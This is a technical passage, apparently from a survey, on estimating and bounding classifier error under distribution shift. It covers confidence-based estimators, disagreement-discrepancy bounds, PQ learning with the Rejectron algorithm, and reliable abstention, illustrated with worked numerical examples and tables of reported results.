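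Under covariate shift, a third of indoor photographs still show dogs, so the target error is 20%. Under label shift, half of all dogs are still outdoors. The 40% of photographs taken outdoors then imply that 80% of all photographs show dogs, half of them indoors, so the error is 40%. Either assumption gives an exact answer, but the unlabelled photographs fit both. (Garg and colleagues state that in a similar example with two Gaussian classes, the two errors differ for every classifier. This is too strong, since they coincide if the classes are equally common in the source and have equal variances, and the classifier's threshold lies midway between them. One classifier for which they differ is enough for the argument.)

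*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) had already shown that covariate shift is a weak assumption for learning a good target classifier. It considered two further assumptions, that the source and target inputs are similar and that some classifier in the chosen class has low error on both distributions. Without target labels, no algorithm can guarantee a good target classifier from covariate shift and only one of these two assumptions.

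When target inputs are unlike source inputs, as in the thick fog, some classifier may be right about both clear and foggy animals, but the source data are not enough to identify it. Even similar inputs are not enough to bound the target error. Suppose every source input is a multiple of 0.002 and every target input lies halfway between two neighboring multiples. No input occurs in both distributions, so covariate shift holds whatever the target's labels are. Each target point could therefore have the opposite label from a source point only 0.001 away. The margin bound for small moves rules out this case only by assuming that points keep their labels when they move.

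A common remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to source examples that resemble the target. Ben David and colleagues prove that this reweighting can greatly improve learning on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks have indistinguishable training data.

Some bounds include a term that cannot be computed without target labels. *OT Score* (Zhang, Liu and Cloninger, 2025) restates one by Redko and colleagues. Apart from sampling terms, the target error is at most the source error, plus the Wasserstein distance between the two input distributions (the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one into the other), plus λ. The unknown term λ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier achieves. For the discs after half a turn, the source error and the Wasserstein distance are both zero, but λ is 100%, because a classifier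 that is right about a point in the source is wrong about it in the target.

Zhang and colleagues also give conditions under which moving the target points back onto the source, with the least total movement, restores the correct labels. For two equally common classes, nearly all the points of each class must lie in a bounded region, in both source and target. The diameters of these four regions plus the distances between regions of the same class must total less than the sum of the distances between regions of different classes. For example, the condition holds if every diameter is 1, same-class regions are 2 apart, and different-class regions are 5 apart, since 8 is less than 10. If each region holds 99% of its class, the classifier then labels at least 93% of the moved points correctly. Checking the condition requires knowing where each target class lies, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge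 that it is difficult to verify in practice.

Unlabelled target data are still valuable when the assumptions hold. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under strong assumptions, the total number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of these samples can be unlabelled target points, and no more labelled source points are needed than in ordinary learning.

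### Average thresholded confidence

In practice, people often estimate target error from the classifier's confidence. The simplest estimate is one minus the average maximum softmax probability. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which sets a threshold on labelled source data so that the share of points below it equals the classifier's source error, then estimates target error as the share of target points below the same threshold.

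Suppose ten source points have confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55, and the classifier is wrong about two of them. Two points also fall below a threshold of 0.7. If ten target points have confidences of 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.75, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.52, three fall below 0.7, so the estimated error is 30%. Using the average confidence of 0.80 instead would give an estimate of 20%. With two classes, thresholding the margin would give the same estimate as thresholding the confidence.

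The method does not assume that the points below the threshold are the mistakes. In the source, the mistakes might be at 0.90 and 0.55, so that one mistake above the threshold cancels one correct prediction below it. The estimate is right for the target if mistakes above the threshold and correct predictions below it are again equally common. If the target instead has three mistakes above the threshold and one correct prediction below it, the classifier is wrong about five of the ten points, and the estimate of 30% is 20 percentage points too low. Any shift that produces confident mistakes lowers the estimate relative to the true error in this way, including one that moves inputs far enough out for a ReLU network's confidence to grow.

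Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate for a simple family of shifts. The classifier relies partly on a misleading feature, and the target differs from the source only in how often that feature misleads. Suppose that, among the points it misleads, the useful feature is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The classifier is wrong below 2 and grows more confident with distance from 2. It is therefore wrong about 20% of this group, and the threshold is set so that the 20% between 1 and 3 count as low-confidence. If the group becomes more common, the error and the estimate rise together. But if the group's useful feature also lies only between 0 and 2.5 in the target, the classifier is wrong about 80% of the group, while only 60% count as low-confidence.

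In the paper's experiments, the method was usually much more accurate than average confidence. With one network on ImageNet, the method's estimates for natural shifts were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. It did far worse when the target contained new varieties of the known classes, as when a classifier has learned "dog" from golden retrievers and then receives huskies. On Nonliving-26, one such dataset, its estimates were off by an average of 18 points.

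### Estimates from class proportions and logits

Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, explain why average confidence tends to underestimate error. Average confidence measures how far each softmax output is from the nearest one-hot label, which is the classifier's own prediction, so no other set of labels would give a lower estimate.

Confidence optimal transport assumes that the target has the same class proportions as the source. It assigns labels to the target points in those proportions, choosing the assignment that best fits the softmax outputs, and uses the average mismatch as the estimated error. Suppose half the source images show cats and half show dogs, but the classifier calls eight of ten target images cats and two dogs, each with 90% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 10%. Confidence optimal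 transport has to assign five labels of each kind, so three images that the classifier calls cats are labeled "dog", with a mismatch of 0.9 each. The other seven have a mismatch of 0.1 each, so the estimate is 34%.

If half the target images are cats, at least three of the ten predictions must be wrong. Knowing the class proportions can therefore prove that the error is at least 30%, but not that it is low, because a classifier could predict the right number of cats and be wrong about every image. If 80% of the target images are cats, the estimate of 34% may be much too high.

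Lu and colleagues also tested a version that applies a threshold to the mismatches, just as average thresholded confidence applies one to confidence. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true error, in percentage points.

| Dataset and shift | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | Transport | Thresholded transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 9.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
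| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new varieties | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Online comments | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

Thresholded transport does best on three of the five datasets and worst on the online comments, where the class proportions change. Even the best method is off by more than ten points on Nonliving-26. On some shifts of that dataset, thresholded confidence estimated the error at about 10% when the true error was close to 100%. Lu and colleagues prove lower bounds on their estimate but no upper bound on the true error.

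In *MANO*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) use the logits as measures of distance to the class boundaries. They assume that good boundaries pass through regions with few data points, so large distances indicate reliable predictions. To compute their score, they normalize each target point's logits to sum to one, raise every value to the fourth power, average over all points and classes, and take the fourth root. With two classes, the score is 0.5 if every normalized output is (0.5, 0.5) and 0.84 if every one is (1, 0).

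Softmax normalization exponentiates the logits, which can exaggerate errors in them. When a check on the whole dataset suggests poor calibration, Xie and colleagues therefore replace the exponential of a logit q with 1 + q + q²/2. For a logit of 6, this gives 25 instead of 403. Their score is meant to rise in line with accuracy across datasets, so converting it into an error rate would require some labelled shifted datasets. The score also depends on the assumption about boundaries. After the discs swap places, the original boundary still runs through the empty gap and the margins are as wide as before, but every prediction is wrong.

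### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, aim for an upper bound rather than an accurate estimate. A classifier's error is the rate at which it disagrees with the true labels. Therefore

target error = source error + (disagreement with the true labels on the target − disagreement with the true labels on the source).

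The term in brackets is the disagreement discrepancy between the classifier and the true labelling. It is unknown because the target labels are missing. Rosenfeld and Garg replace the true labelling with a critic, a second classifier trained to agree with the first on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true labelling's, substituting it for the bracketed term gives an upper bound on the target error.

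Suppose the source error is 5%, and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 2% of source points and 30% of target points. The discrepancy is 28 percentage points and the bound is 33%, plus a sampling term of

√((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T)),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target points and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 10,000 points of each kind and δ = 1%, this adds 3.4 points, for a bound of 36.4%. With only 68 target points, as in some of the experiments, it adds 18.7.

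The bound is only "almost" provable because it assumes that the critic's discrepancy is large enough. Apart from sampling terms, this assumption is equivalent to the bound, so unlabelled data cannot confirm it. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the assumption is reasonable because nobody chose the true labels to make this classifier fail, whereas the critic is trained to look for the worst case.

How reasonable it is depends on which critics are allowed. A sufficiently flexible critic could agree on every source point and disagree on every target point whenever the two sets do not overlap, which would give a useless bound of 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only critics that are linear in the network's last-layer features or in its logits. New-class points do not automatically invalidate the bound. The true labelling disagrees with the classifier on every aeroplane, but the bound still holds if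 the critic disagrees on enough target points of any kind. It does fail for the discs that have swapped places. Their inputs have the same distribution as the source, so no critic can have a discrepancy above zero, and the bound equals the source error although the true error is 100%. (The theory excludes this case by assuming that one labelling is correct for both distributions.)

The experiments covered 11 image datasets and several training methods, with δ = 1%. The table gives the average difference between predicted and true error, and the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than predicted. The last column covers networks trained to make source and target features hard to tell apart, and the other two cover the rest.

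| Method | Average difference (points) | Prediction high enough | Prediction high enough, features trained to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 2% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% | 18% |
| Transport | 6.9 | 26% | 18% |
| Discrepancy, critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Discrepancy, critic on logits | 15.0 | 99% | 75% |
| Discrepancy, critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% | 42% |

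Thresholded confidence underestimated the error in 70% of cases, by an average of 8.4 points, and the shortfall tended to grow with the true error. Rosenfeld and Garg tried to correct such estimates by leaving out one dataset and scaling or shifting the estimates to be high enough on the others. The corrected estimates were somewhat less reliable than intended on the dataset left out, and were less accurate than the discrepancy bound.

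The discrepancy bound is reliable but loose. It exceeds the true error by 15 points on average, so a classifier with a true error of 20% would get a bound of about 35%. That may be enough to rule out a very high error rate, but not to show that the error is below 5%.

The bound is less reliable in the last column because it can rise far above the source error only if source and target points can be told apart. A critic with discrepancy Δ can distinguish them by guessing "target" whenever it disagrees with the classifier. With equal numbers of each, this guess is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. If training makes the features so similar that no linear rule is right more than 55% of the time, the discrepancy cannot exceed 10 points. The bound is then at most 10 points above the source error, plus the sampling term, however many target points the classifier gets wrong.

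### Training better critics

Counting disagreements gives no gradient to train on, so Rosenfeld and Garg train the critic with a smooth surrogate loss. On target points, this loss falls as the critic lowers the logit of the classifier's predicted class relative to the average of the other logits. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, optimizing this surrogate can miss the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic.

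The average of the other classes' logits is a poor measure of disagreement, because a critic disagrees if even one of those logits is higher than the logit for the classifier's predicted class. Suppose the classifier predicts the first of three classes. A critic with logits (3, 5, −5) disagrees, but its first logit is 3 above the average of the others, so its loss is ln(1 + e³), or 3.05. A critic with logits (1, 0.9, 0.9) agrees and has a loss of only 0.74. Marchant and colleagues instead use −ln(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the classifier's predicted class. This loss is 0.13 for the critic that disagrees and 0.44 for the one that agrees.

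The problem affects inputs that are somewhat more common in the target than in the source. The critic should disagree on all of them to maximize the discrepancy. With ten classes, the older surrogate can lead the critic to agree wherever the source density is between 56% and 100% of the target density. The critic then finds too small a discrepancy, so the bound looks tighter than it should.

Marchant and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and their loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. When they altered half the target images to make the bound fail, it gave a larger discrepancy than either of two earlier losses in every case. The new loss also improved a harmful-shift test, which raises an alarm when a critic can disagree with the classifier unusually often on target data. On heart disease records with five classes and only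 ten target samples, the test's AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.91.

In the replication, the bound failed more often than its guarantee allows for small values of δ, with either loss, whereas Rosenfeld and Garg had found failure rates within the guaranteed limits. The replication included networks trained to match source and target features, which Rosenfeld and Garg had left out of their check, and this may explain some of the difference. With enough data, training with a consistent loss finds the largest discrepancy that any linear critic can achieve, but the true labelling can still have a larger one.

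Mishra and Liu (2025) try to tighten the bound in *ODD*. Where source and target inputs overlap, training pushes the critic both to agree and to disagree with the classifier, and they argue that the critic ends up disagreeing more than necessary. They train another classifier to tell source from target inputs and multiply each target point's disagreement loss by the probability that the point comes from the target, so points in the overlap count less.

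When the critics used logits and the features had not been trained to match, the average gap between the bound and the true error fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points. The share of bounds that held also fell, from 99% to 93%, a considerable loss for a method whose main advantage is reliability. For a small range of δ, the failure rate slightly exceeded the guaranteed maximum. Mishra and Liu suspect that their method sometimes overestimates the overlap.

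Their theorem also assumes that, within the overlap, the classifier's mistakes contribute no more to its target error than to its source error. This can fail even under covariate shift. Suppose night photographs make up 20% of the source and 50% of the target, and the classifier mislabels one in five of them but no daytime photographs. Both kinds of photograph occur in both distributions, so the overlap can include everything, yet the error rises from 4% to 10%. Reweighting the source examples would correctly estimate the 10% target error here, because covariate shift holds and the source contains every kind of target photograph.

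## Theorems on abstaining with a guaranteed error rate

If a classifier may abstain, an engineer needs a bound only on the mistakes it makes when it answers, not on its error over the whole target. The usual approach is to choose a margin threshold on source data and apply it to the target data. No threshold chosen this way can guarantee a low error rate on every target unless the classifier makes no mistakes on inputs with margins above it.

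### One repeated mistake

Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs accepts every prediction with a margin above 5, and it labels one photograph of a dog "cat" with a margin of 8. If the target distribution consists of near-copies of that photograph, the classifier accepts and mislabels all of them, so its selective risk is 100%. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues make this argument in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) against every method that decides what to accept without looking at the target, including methods that use the softmax, distances from the training data or scores learned during training. Raising the threshold to 9 helps only if the classifier makes no mistakes with margins above 9.

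The argument assumes that the target distribution can concentrate on inputs the classifier gets wrong. A spammer can arrange this by finding one explicit image that gets past a filter and sending many variations of it. It can also happen without an adversary. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 receives many similar scans of COVID-19 patients.

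Many natural shifts are milder. If no input is more than Λ times as common in the target as in the source, the fraction of inputs that a classifier accepts and mislabels can grow by at most a factor of Λ. For Λ = 10, a classifier that accepts and mislabels 0.1% of source inputs would do so for at most 1% of target inputs. But engineers rarely know Λ, and it is infinite if the target contains anything the source never produces.

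With unlabelled target data, an engineer can see when the target contains far more near-identical photographs than the source, even though each photograph may look normal on its own. The engineer can do this if the inputs arrive in batches, or by checking each day's predictions afterwards.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues turn this idea into a definition, PQ learning, named after the source distribution P and the target distribution Q. The learner receives n labelled source points and n unlabelled target points. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it is willing to predict. If f is the true labelling, the requirement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

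P(x is outside S) + Q(x is in S and h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε.

This must hold for every source, every target and every f in a given class of classifiers. Rejecting everything makes the first term 1, and accepting everything can make the second term large.

The definition limits rejection on the source because no limit on target rejection could always hold. If every target image is unlike anything in the source, rejecting them all may be the right decision.

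The second term counts mistakes on accepted points as a share of all target points, whereas selective risk counts them as a share of accepted points only. If the bound on it is 1% and the classifier accepts only 2% of the target, half of the accepted predictions could be wrong. Dividing the term by the coverage, which can be estimated from unlabelled target data, gives the selective risk. At 80% coverage, a 1% bound on the second term becomes a 1.25% bound on selective risk.

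The theory has two labels and assumes that some classifier f in the class labels every input correctly. If the labels are "cat" and "dog", an aeroplane breaks this assumption because neither label is correct. If they are "cat" and "anything else", the aeroplane has a correct label, but the class must then contain a classifier that labels cats, dogs and aeroplanes correctly.

### Intervals on a line

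Suppose the true rule labels a number positive if it lies in some unknown interval. The source data include positives at 4, 5 and 6, and the nearest negatives are at 2 and 9. The interval must then start between 2 and 4 and end between 6 and 9. A learner that abstains on everything in those two gaps makes no mistakes elsewhere, whatever the target distribution is.

The problem is harder when all the source points are negative. The interval can't contain any of them, so it must lie in a gap between two neighbouring points, but it could be in any gap. Without target data, a learner would have to reject every gap to be safe. A learner that has a target sample can reject only the gaps that contain more than k target points and label everything else negative. The true interval overlaps at most one accepted gap, so the learner makes at most k mistakes on the target sample.

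With 10,000 source points, 10,000 target points and k = 100, mistakes make up at most 1% of the target sample. Fewer than 100 gaps can contain more than 100 target points. An average gap has a probability of 1/10,001 under the source, so the rejected gaps typically account for about 1% of the source. If they were the widest gaps, they would account for nearly 6%. Lowering k to 10 lowers the limit on mistakes to 0.1%, but up to 1,000 gaps may then be rejected, or about 10% of the source. The two rates are roughly equal when k is about √n, at about 1/√n each.

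### Rejectron

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, does the same for any class of classifiers:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled source data. Accept every input to begin with.
2. Search the class for a classifier c that agrees with h on every source point and disagrees with it on as many accepted target points as possible.
3. If c disagrees on at most a share ε of the target points, stop. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h differ, and return to step 2.

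Suppose there are 1,000 target points and ε is 5%. In the first round, the search finds a classifier that disagrees with h on 300 of them, so the algorithm rejects those. In the second round, it finds one that disagrees on 80 more, and the algorithm rejects those too. In the third round, the largest disagreement it can find is on 40 points, so the algorithm stops with 620 points accepted.

At most 40 of those 620 predictions can be wrong. The true labelling f also belongs to the class, and it agrees with h on all the source data because h made no training errors. If h were wrong about more than 40 accepted points, f would disagree with h on all of them, and the search could have returned f as a larger disagreement. On the target sample, accepted mistakes therefore make up at most 4% of all points, and the selective risk is at most 40/620, or about 6.5%.

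The algorithm never rejects a source point it was trained on. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the target, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds and the rejected region depends on only a few classifiers. If the class of classifiers has a small VC dimension, a region that simple with no source training points in it contains little of the source distribution.

Each search is an ordinary training problem. The training set contains each source point n + 1 times, with the label h gives it, and each accepted target point once, with the opposite label. The repetition makes one disagreement with h on the source outweigh any number on the target.

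The search resembles training a critic for disagreement discrepancy, but Rejectron uses the disagreement to decide which points to reject instead of adding it to an error bound.

### How much data the guarantee needs

For a class of VC dimension d, accepted mistakes are at most 2ε* and source rejection at most ε*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With d = 10 and δ = 1%, 100,000 points of each kind give bounds of about 20% on mistakes and 10% on rejection. Ten million of each lower these bounds to 2.3% and 1.2%. With d = 1 million, the bound on mistakes stays above 100% until there are about 670 million points of each kind.

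Up to logarithmic factors, the rate is √(d/n), whereas ordinary learning without a shift achieves d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled target data.

An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose 10,000 rare inputs each have a probability of one in a million under the source, and exactly 100 of them are positive. The target consists of these 10,000 inputs in equal proportions. With a million source points, about 3,700 of the rare inputs never appear in the training data, and about 37 of those are positive. A learner that accepts the 3,700 and labels them negative is wrong on 37 in 10,000 target points, or 0.37%. If it rejects them, it rejects 3,700 in a million source points, which is also 0.37%. Here d is 100 and n is a million, so √(d/n) is 1%, while d/n is only 0.01%.

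### How much of the target the classifier rejects

The classifier's rejection rate on the target is at most its rejection rate on the source plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any set of inputs. If the source rejection rate is 1% and the distance is 20%, the classifier rejects at most 21% of the target. When source and target don't overlap, the distance is 100%, so the bound is useless.

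A second bound on the target rejection rate is often tighter. Inputs that are at most Λ times as common in the target as in the source contribute at most Λ times the source rejection rate. Suppose night photographs make up 1% of the source and half the target, and nothing else changes. The total variation distance is 49%, so with a source rejection rate of 0.1%, the first bound is 49.1%. No photograph is more than 50 times as common in the target as in the source, so the second bound is 5%.

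Rejections may also be more common for some groups of people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues mention commercial systems that classify gender from photographs and are highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces. They advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more diverse data or not using machine learning.

### When no classifier in the class is perfect

Classifiers seldom fit real data exactly. Suppose the best classifier in the class has an error rate of at most η on both source and target. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in some such cases, however much data there is, the fraction of target examples accepted and misclassified plus the fraction of source examples rejected is on average at least √(η/8). With η = 1%, this lower bound is 3.5%.

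The guarantee for Rejectron is much weaker than that. The algorithm has to allow some disagreement on the source, so it needs the value of η in advance. Apart from sampling terms, it guarantees accepted mistakes of at most 2√(2η) + 2η and source rejection of at most 4√(2η). For η = 1%, these bounds are 30% and 57%. They fall to about 3% and 6% only when η is 0.01%.

In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) prove a better trade-off for certain source distributions. Suppose the classifier with the lowest sum of source and target errors has an error of 1% on each, and no other classifier in the class does better on the source. If the user allows a fraction r of the source to be rejected, accepted mistakes are at most 1% + 2%/r, plus a small term. Rejecting 10% of the source gives a bound of 21%, and rejecting 20% gives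 11%, both far above the 1% target error that this classifier achieves without abstaining.

### Experiments on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on eight lower-case letters, with 56,000 images as the source. Both targets contained 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lower-case letters. In the first target, the other half were capitals. In the second, an adversary made 3,000 copies of one misclassified image of each letter, changing a single pixel slightly in each copy.

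They used a simplified, one-round method that trains a model to tell source images from target images and rejects those that most clearly come from the target. On both targets, some thresholds gave few rejections on the source and few errors among accepted letters. They measured these errors with target labels, which an engineer choosing a threshold usually wouldn't have. Thousands of near-identical copies are also about the easiest group to detect.

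For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, which learns from source data alone when to abstain. Its error rate was 0.81% on the target with capitals and 76.78% on the one with repeated mistakes. The second figure probably covers only the copies. It can't describe the whole target, because SelectiveNet accepted about 79% of ordinary letters and got nearly all of them right. The contrast fits the theory, since a rule fixed in advance can cope well with a natural shift and still fail badly when one mistake repeats.

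### Disagreement and margin as grounds for rejection

A classifier can guarantee correct predictions without target data if it accepts only inputs on which it can't be wrong. In *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) accept an input only if every classifier in the class that fits the source data gives it the same label. The true labelling is one of these classifiers, so every accepted prediction is correct, even if source and target have no inputs in common. No reliable rule can accept more, because if two classifiers that fit the data disagree about an input, either could be the true one.

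The margin measures the distance to one boundary, whereas disagreement depends on which other boundaries would also separate the classes. In the earlier example, the cat and dog discs have radius 2 and are centred at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the trained boundary is the vertical axis. The outlier at (3, 100) has the same margin as a typical cat, but many other lines also separate the discs, and a slightly tilted one puts this point on the dogs' side, so a disagreement rule rejects it. Every separating line puts (100, 0) on the cats' side, so both the disagreement rule and a margin threshold accept that point, which is a mistake if it is an aeroplane.

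A disagreement-based rule can also accept points that a margin threshold rejects. If the data lie on a line, with cats at 0.01 and above and dogs at −0.01 and below, a point at 0.02 has a tiny margin, but every threshold classifier that fits the data labels it a cat.

A margin threshold is a valid rule for abstaining when there is a limit on how wrong the learned boundary can be. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses this for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, with inputs scaled to length one. Let w be the true weight vector and ŵ the learned one, both of length one. If they are at most γ/3 apart, the scores ŵ·x and w·x differ by at most γ/3 on any input. A rule that accepts only inputs with |ŵ·x| of at least 2γ/3 therefore accepts no misclassified inputs, and it accepts every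 input at least γ from the true boundary.

In the example with the discs, a separating line through the origin can tilt at most 48 degrees from the vertical, so the true weight vector is within 0.82 of the learned one. A threshold just above 0.82 is therefore safe once each input is divided by its length. It rejects the outlier at (3, 100), which scores 0.03, but also some ordinary cats near the edge of their disc, whose scores go as low as 0.75.

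The threshold is valid here because the error in ŵ is bounded, not because source points have wide margins. Klivans and colleagues obtain a much tighter bound by letting the learner choose points and query their labels before it sees the target. No comparable bound is available for the boundary of an ordinary trained deep network.

The share of the target that a reliable rule covers depends on where the target lies. Suppose the source is uniform between 0 and 1, the true boundary is at 0.5, and the data rule out every boundary that disagrees with the true one on more than 1% of the source. The uncertain region then runs from 0.49 to 0.51. It contains 2% of the source, but 6% of a target that is uniform between 1/3 and 2/3. Balcan and colleagues bound the expected coverage using a disagreement coefficient, which compares the share of the target in the uncertain region with the disagreement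 allowed on the source. In this example it is 6% divided by 1%, or 6. When no classifier is perfect, their rule accepts an input only if all classifiers with a low enough training error agree on it, so it accepts fewer inputs.

### Accepting or refusing the whole target

In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner either refuses the entire target or accepts it and predicts on every point. If it accepts, its error on the target must be at most ε. If the source and target are the same distribution, the learner must accept. Both requirements must hold with high probability.

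Many of the algorithms compare averages. Suppose one polynomial is always above a classifier's output, another is always below it, and the average gap between them on the source is small. If the averages of all products of a few coordinates are nearly the same on source and target, then so are the averages of the two polynomials, and the classifier must label a similar share of each as positive. A slightly stronger comparison that also uses the trained classifier's outputs is enough to carry its error rate over to the target. The algorithms can therefore check a finite list of averages instead of searching through every possible classifier.

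These tests can reject a target because of a tiny shift. If a coordinate has variance 1 in the source, changing its value to 1,000 in one of every 10,000 points raises the variance to about 101. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that removes such points instead. It looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the target than on the source, rejects the region where the square is largest, and repeats. Nearly all target points in that region are outliers, so the algorithm rejects few others. The paper uses it to build a test that accepts targets within a total variation distance of about ε of the source, and a PQ learner that rejects individual points.

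When no classifier in the class is perfect, the standard guarantee allows a target error of λ + opt + ε, where λ is again the lowest joint error on source and target, and opt is the lowest source error. Without a shift, λ is twice opt, so if the best classifier has 2% error, the guarantee allows 6% plus ε.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the opt term by requiring that, for every classifier f in the class, h's rate of disagreement with f on the target exceeds f's source error by at most ε. The target error of h is at most its disagreement with f plus f's target error, so it is at most ε plus f's source and target errors. The f with the smallest combined error gives a bound of λ + ε, or 4% plus ε in the example. Source labels and unlabelled target points are enough to check the requirement, but λ remains unknown.

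Rejecting whole target distributions is no easier, in general, than rejecting single points. Klivans and colleagues prove that an algorithm that can reject whole targets for every source distribution can be converted into one that rejects single points, with only a moderate increase in running time. When the algorithm rejects a target, it has in effect distinguished a sample of target points from a sample of source points. If the points of one sample are replaced with those of the other, one at a time, the decision must change at some step, which gives a weak test for single points. Combining many weak tests divides the inputs into regions, and the new algorithm rejects points in the regions that contain almost only target points.

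### Stopping partway through a task

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to programs that imitate an expert over many steps, for example in driving a car. The learner has recordings of the expert's actions in the source environment, but its recordings from the target environment don't include actions, as with dashcam footage from other drivers. The learner must rarely stop in the source environment, and in the target environment it must do about as well as the expert until it stops.

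Running Rejectron separately at each step would work, but the number of recordings required grows with the square of the number of steps, a factor of a million for a 1,000-step task. The algorithm SeqRejectron instead compares the learned policy with a small set of validators, other policies that match all the expert's recorded actions. It stops at the first step where any validator would act differently from the learned policy.

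The number of validators needed doesn't depend on the length of the task. Suppose 99 validators and the expert were all drawn at random from the same collection of policies. Each would be equally likely to be the first to differ from the learned policy, so the chance that the expert differs before any validator does is at most 1%. Although the expert is not a random draw, a result from game theory shows that some way of choosing the validators works on average against every policy in the collection.

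This covers deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Two randomized policies can differ slightly at every step without any one difference standing out, so for these the algorithm adds up the differences and stops when the total passes a threshold. The number of labelled recordings then has to grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for deterministic policies.

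Goel, Pei and Wang tried the method on a simulated moon lander trained without wind and tested with it. They used 30 recordings from each environment and chose three validators with a shortcut instead of the theorem's procedure. At a suitable threshold, the program almost never handed control to the expert in still air but often did in wind, which brought landing performance closer to the expert's.

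### Which methods are practical

Rejectron assumes a training procedure that always finds the best classifier in the class. Finding it is easy for intervals on a line but not for linear classifiers with many inputs. According to Goel, Shetty and colleagues, PQ learning of linear classifiers with d inputs probably takes time that grows as e^√d if the source can be any distribution. With 10,000 inputs, that is about 10⁴³ steps. Klivans and colleagues show that the difficulty remains for methods that refuse whole targets, even if the source has a wide margin, with every point well away from the boundary. But their algorithm runs in polynomial time for any source if it can choose points to label.

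Faster methods that don't use such queries assume a particular source distribution but allow any target distribution. The table gives running times for PQ learning, omitting constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents. The first three rows come from Goel, Shetty and colleagues. The last two come from Chandrasekaran and colleagues and hold for a fixed ε.

| Classifiers | Source distribution | Running time |
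|---|---|---|
| Linear, one of them perfect | Gaussian | d^(log(1/ε)) |
| Linear, none perfect | Gaussian, or uniform on binary inputs | d^(1/ε⁴) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform on binary inputs | d^(log(s/ε)) |
| "Or" of several "and" conditions, size s | Uniform on binary inputs | d^(log² s) |
| Combinations of a fixed number of linear classifiers | Log-concave, such as a Gaussian | Polynomial in d |

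With 100 inputs and ε = 0.1, the first row gives about 40,000 steps and the second gives 100 to the power 10,000. Only the first is feasible, and it requires Gaussian data and a perfect linear classifier. For linear classifiers, Balcan and colleagues can check a single point by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem. They leave an efficient method for neural networks as an open question.

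*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for learning neural networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, the sigmoid, if the source distribution is bounded and satisfies a further condition on its tails. The networks predict numbers instead of classes, and the algorithm rejects whole target distributions instead of abstaining on single points.

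An engineer could still run Rejectron with deep networks, using ordinary training for each search. If training failed to find the network with the largest disagreement, the algorithm could stop too early and accept more mistakes than the bound allows. As with the critics for disagreement discrepancy, a network that is too flexible could also disagree with h on every new target point, and the algorithm would then reject them all, including ordinary cats and dogs.

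## Certificates from labelled calibration data and their limits under shift

A simpler guarantee than Rejectron's works for any trained network and any score, including the margin. An engineer runs the network on a labelled calibration set, counts the mistakes among the accepted predictions, and uses the count to compute an upper bound on the error rate. The bound is valid only if the calibration points and the points the network receives in use are drawn independently from the same distribution.

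### Counting mistakes among accepted predictions

Suppose the engineer decides in advance to accept every prediction with a margin above 5. In the calibration set, m points pass this threshold, and the network is wrong on k of them. If the true error rate among accepted predictions is u, the number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of u at which the chance of k or fewer mistakes is δ, the allowed probability of failure. With no mistakes, that chance is (1 − u)ᵐ, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/m).

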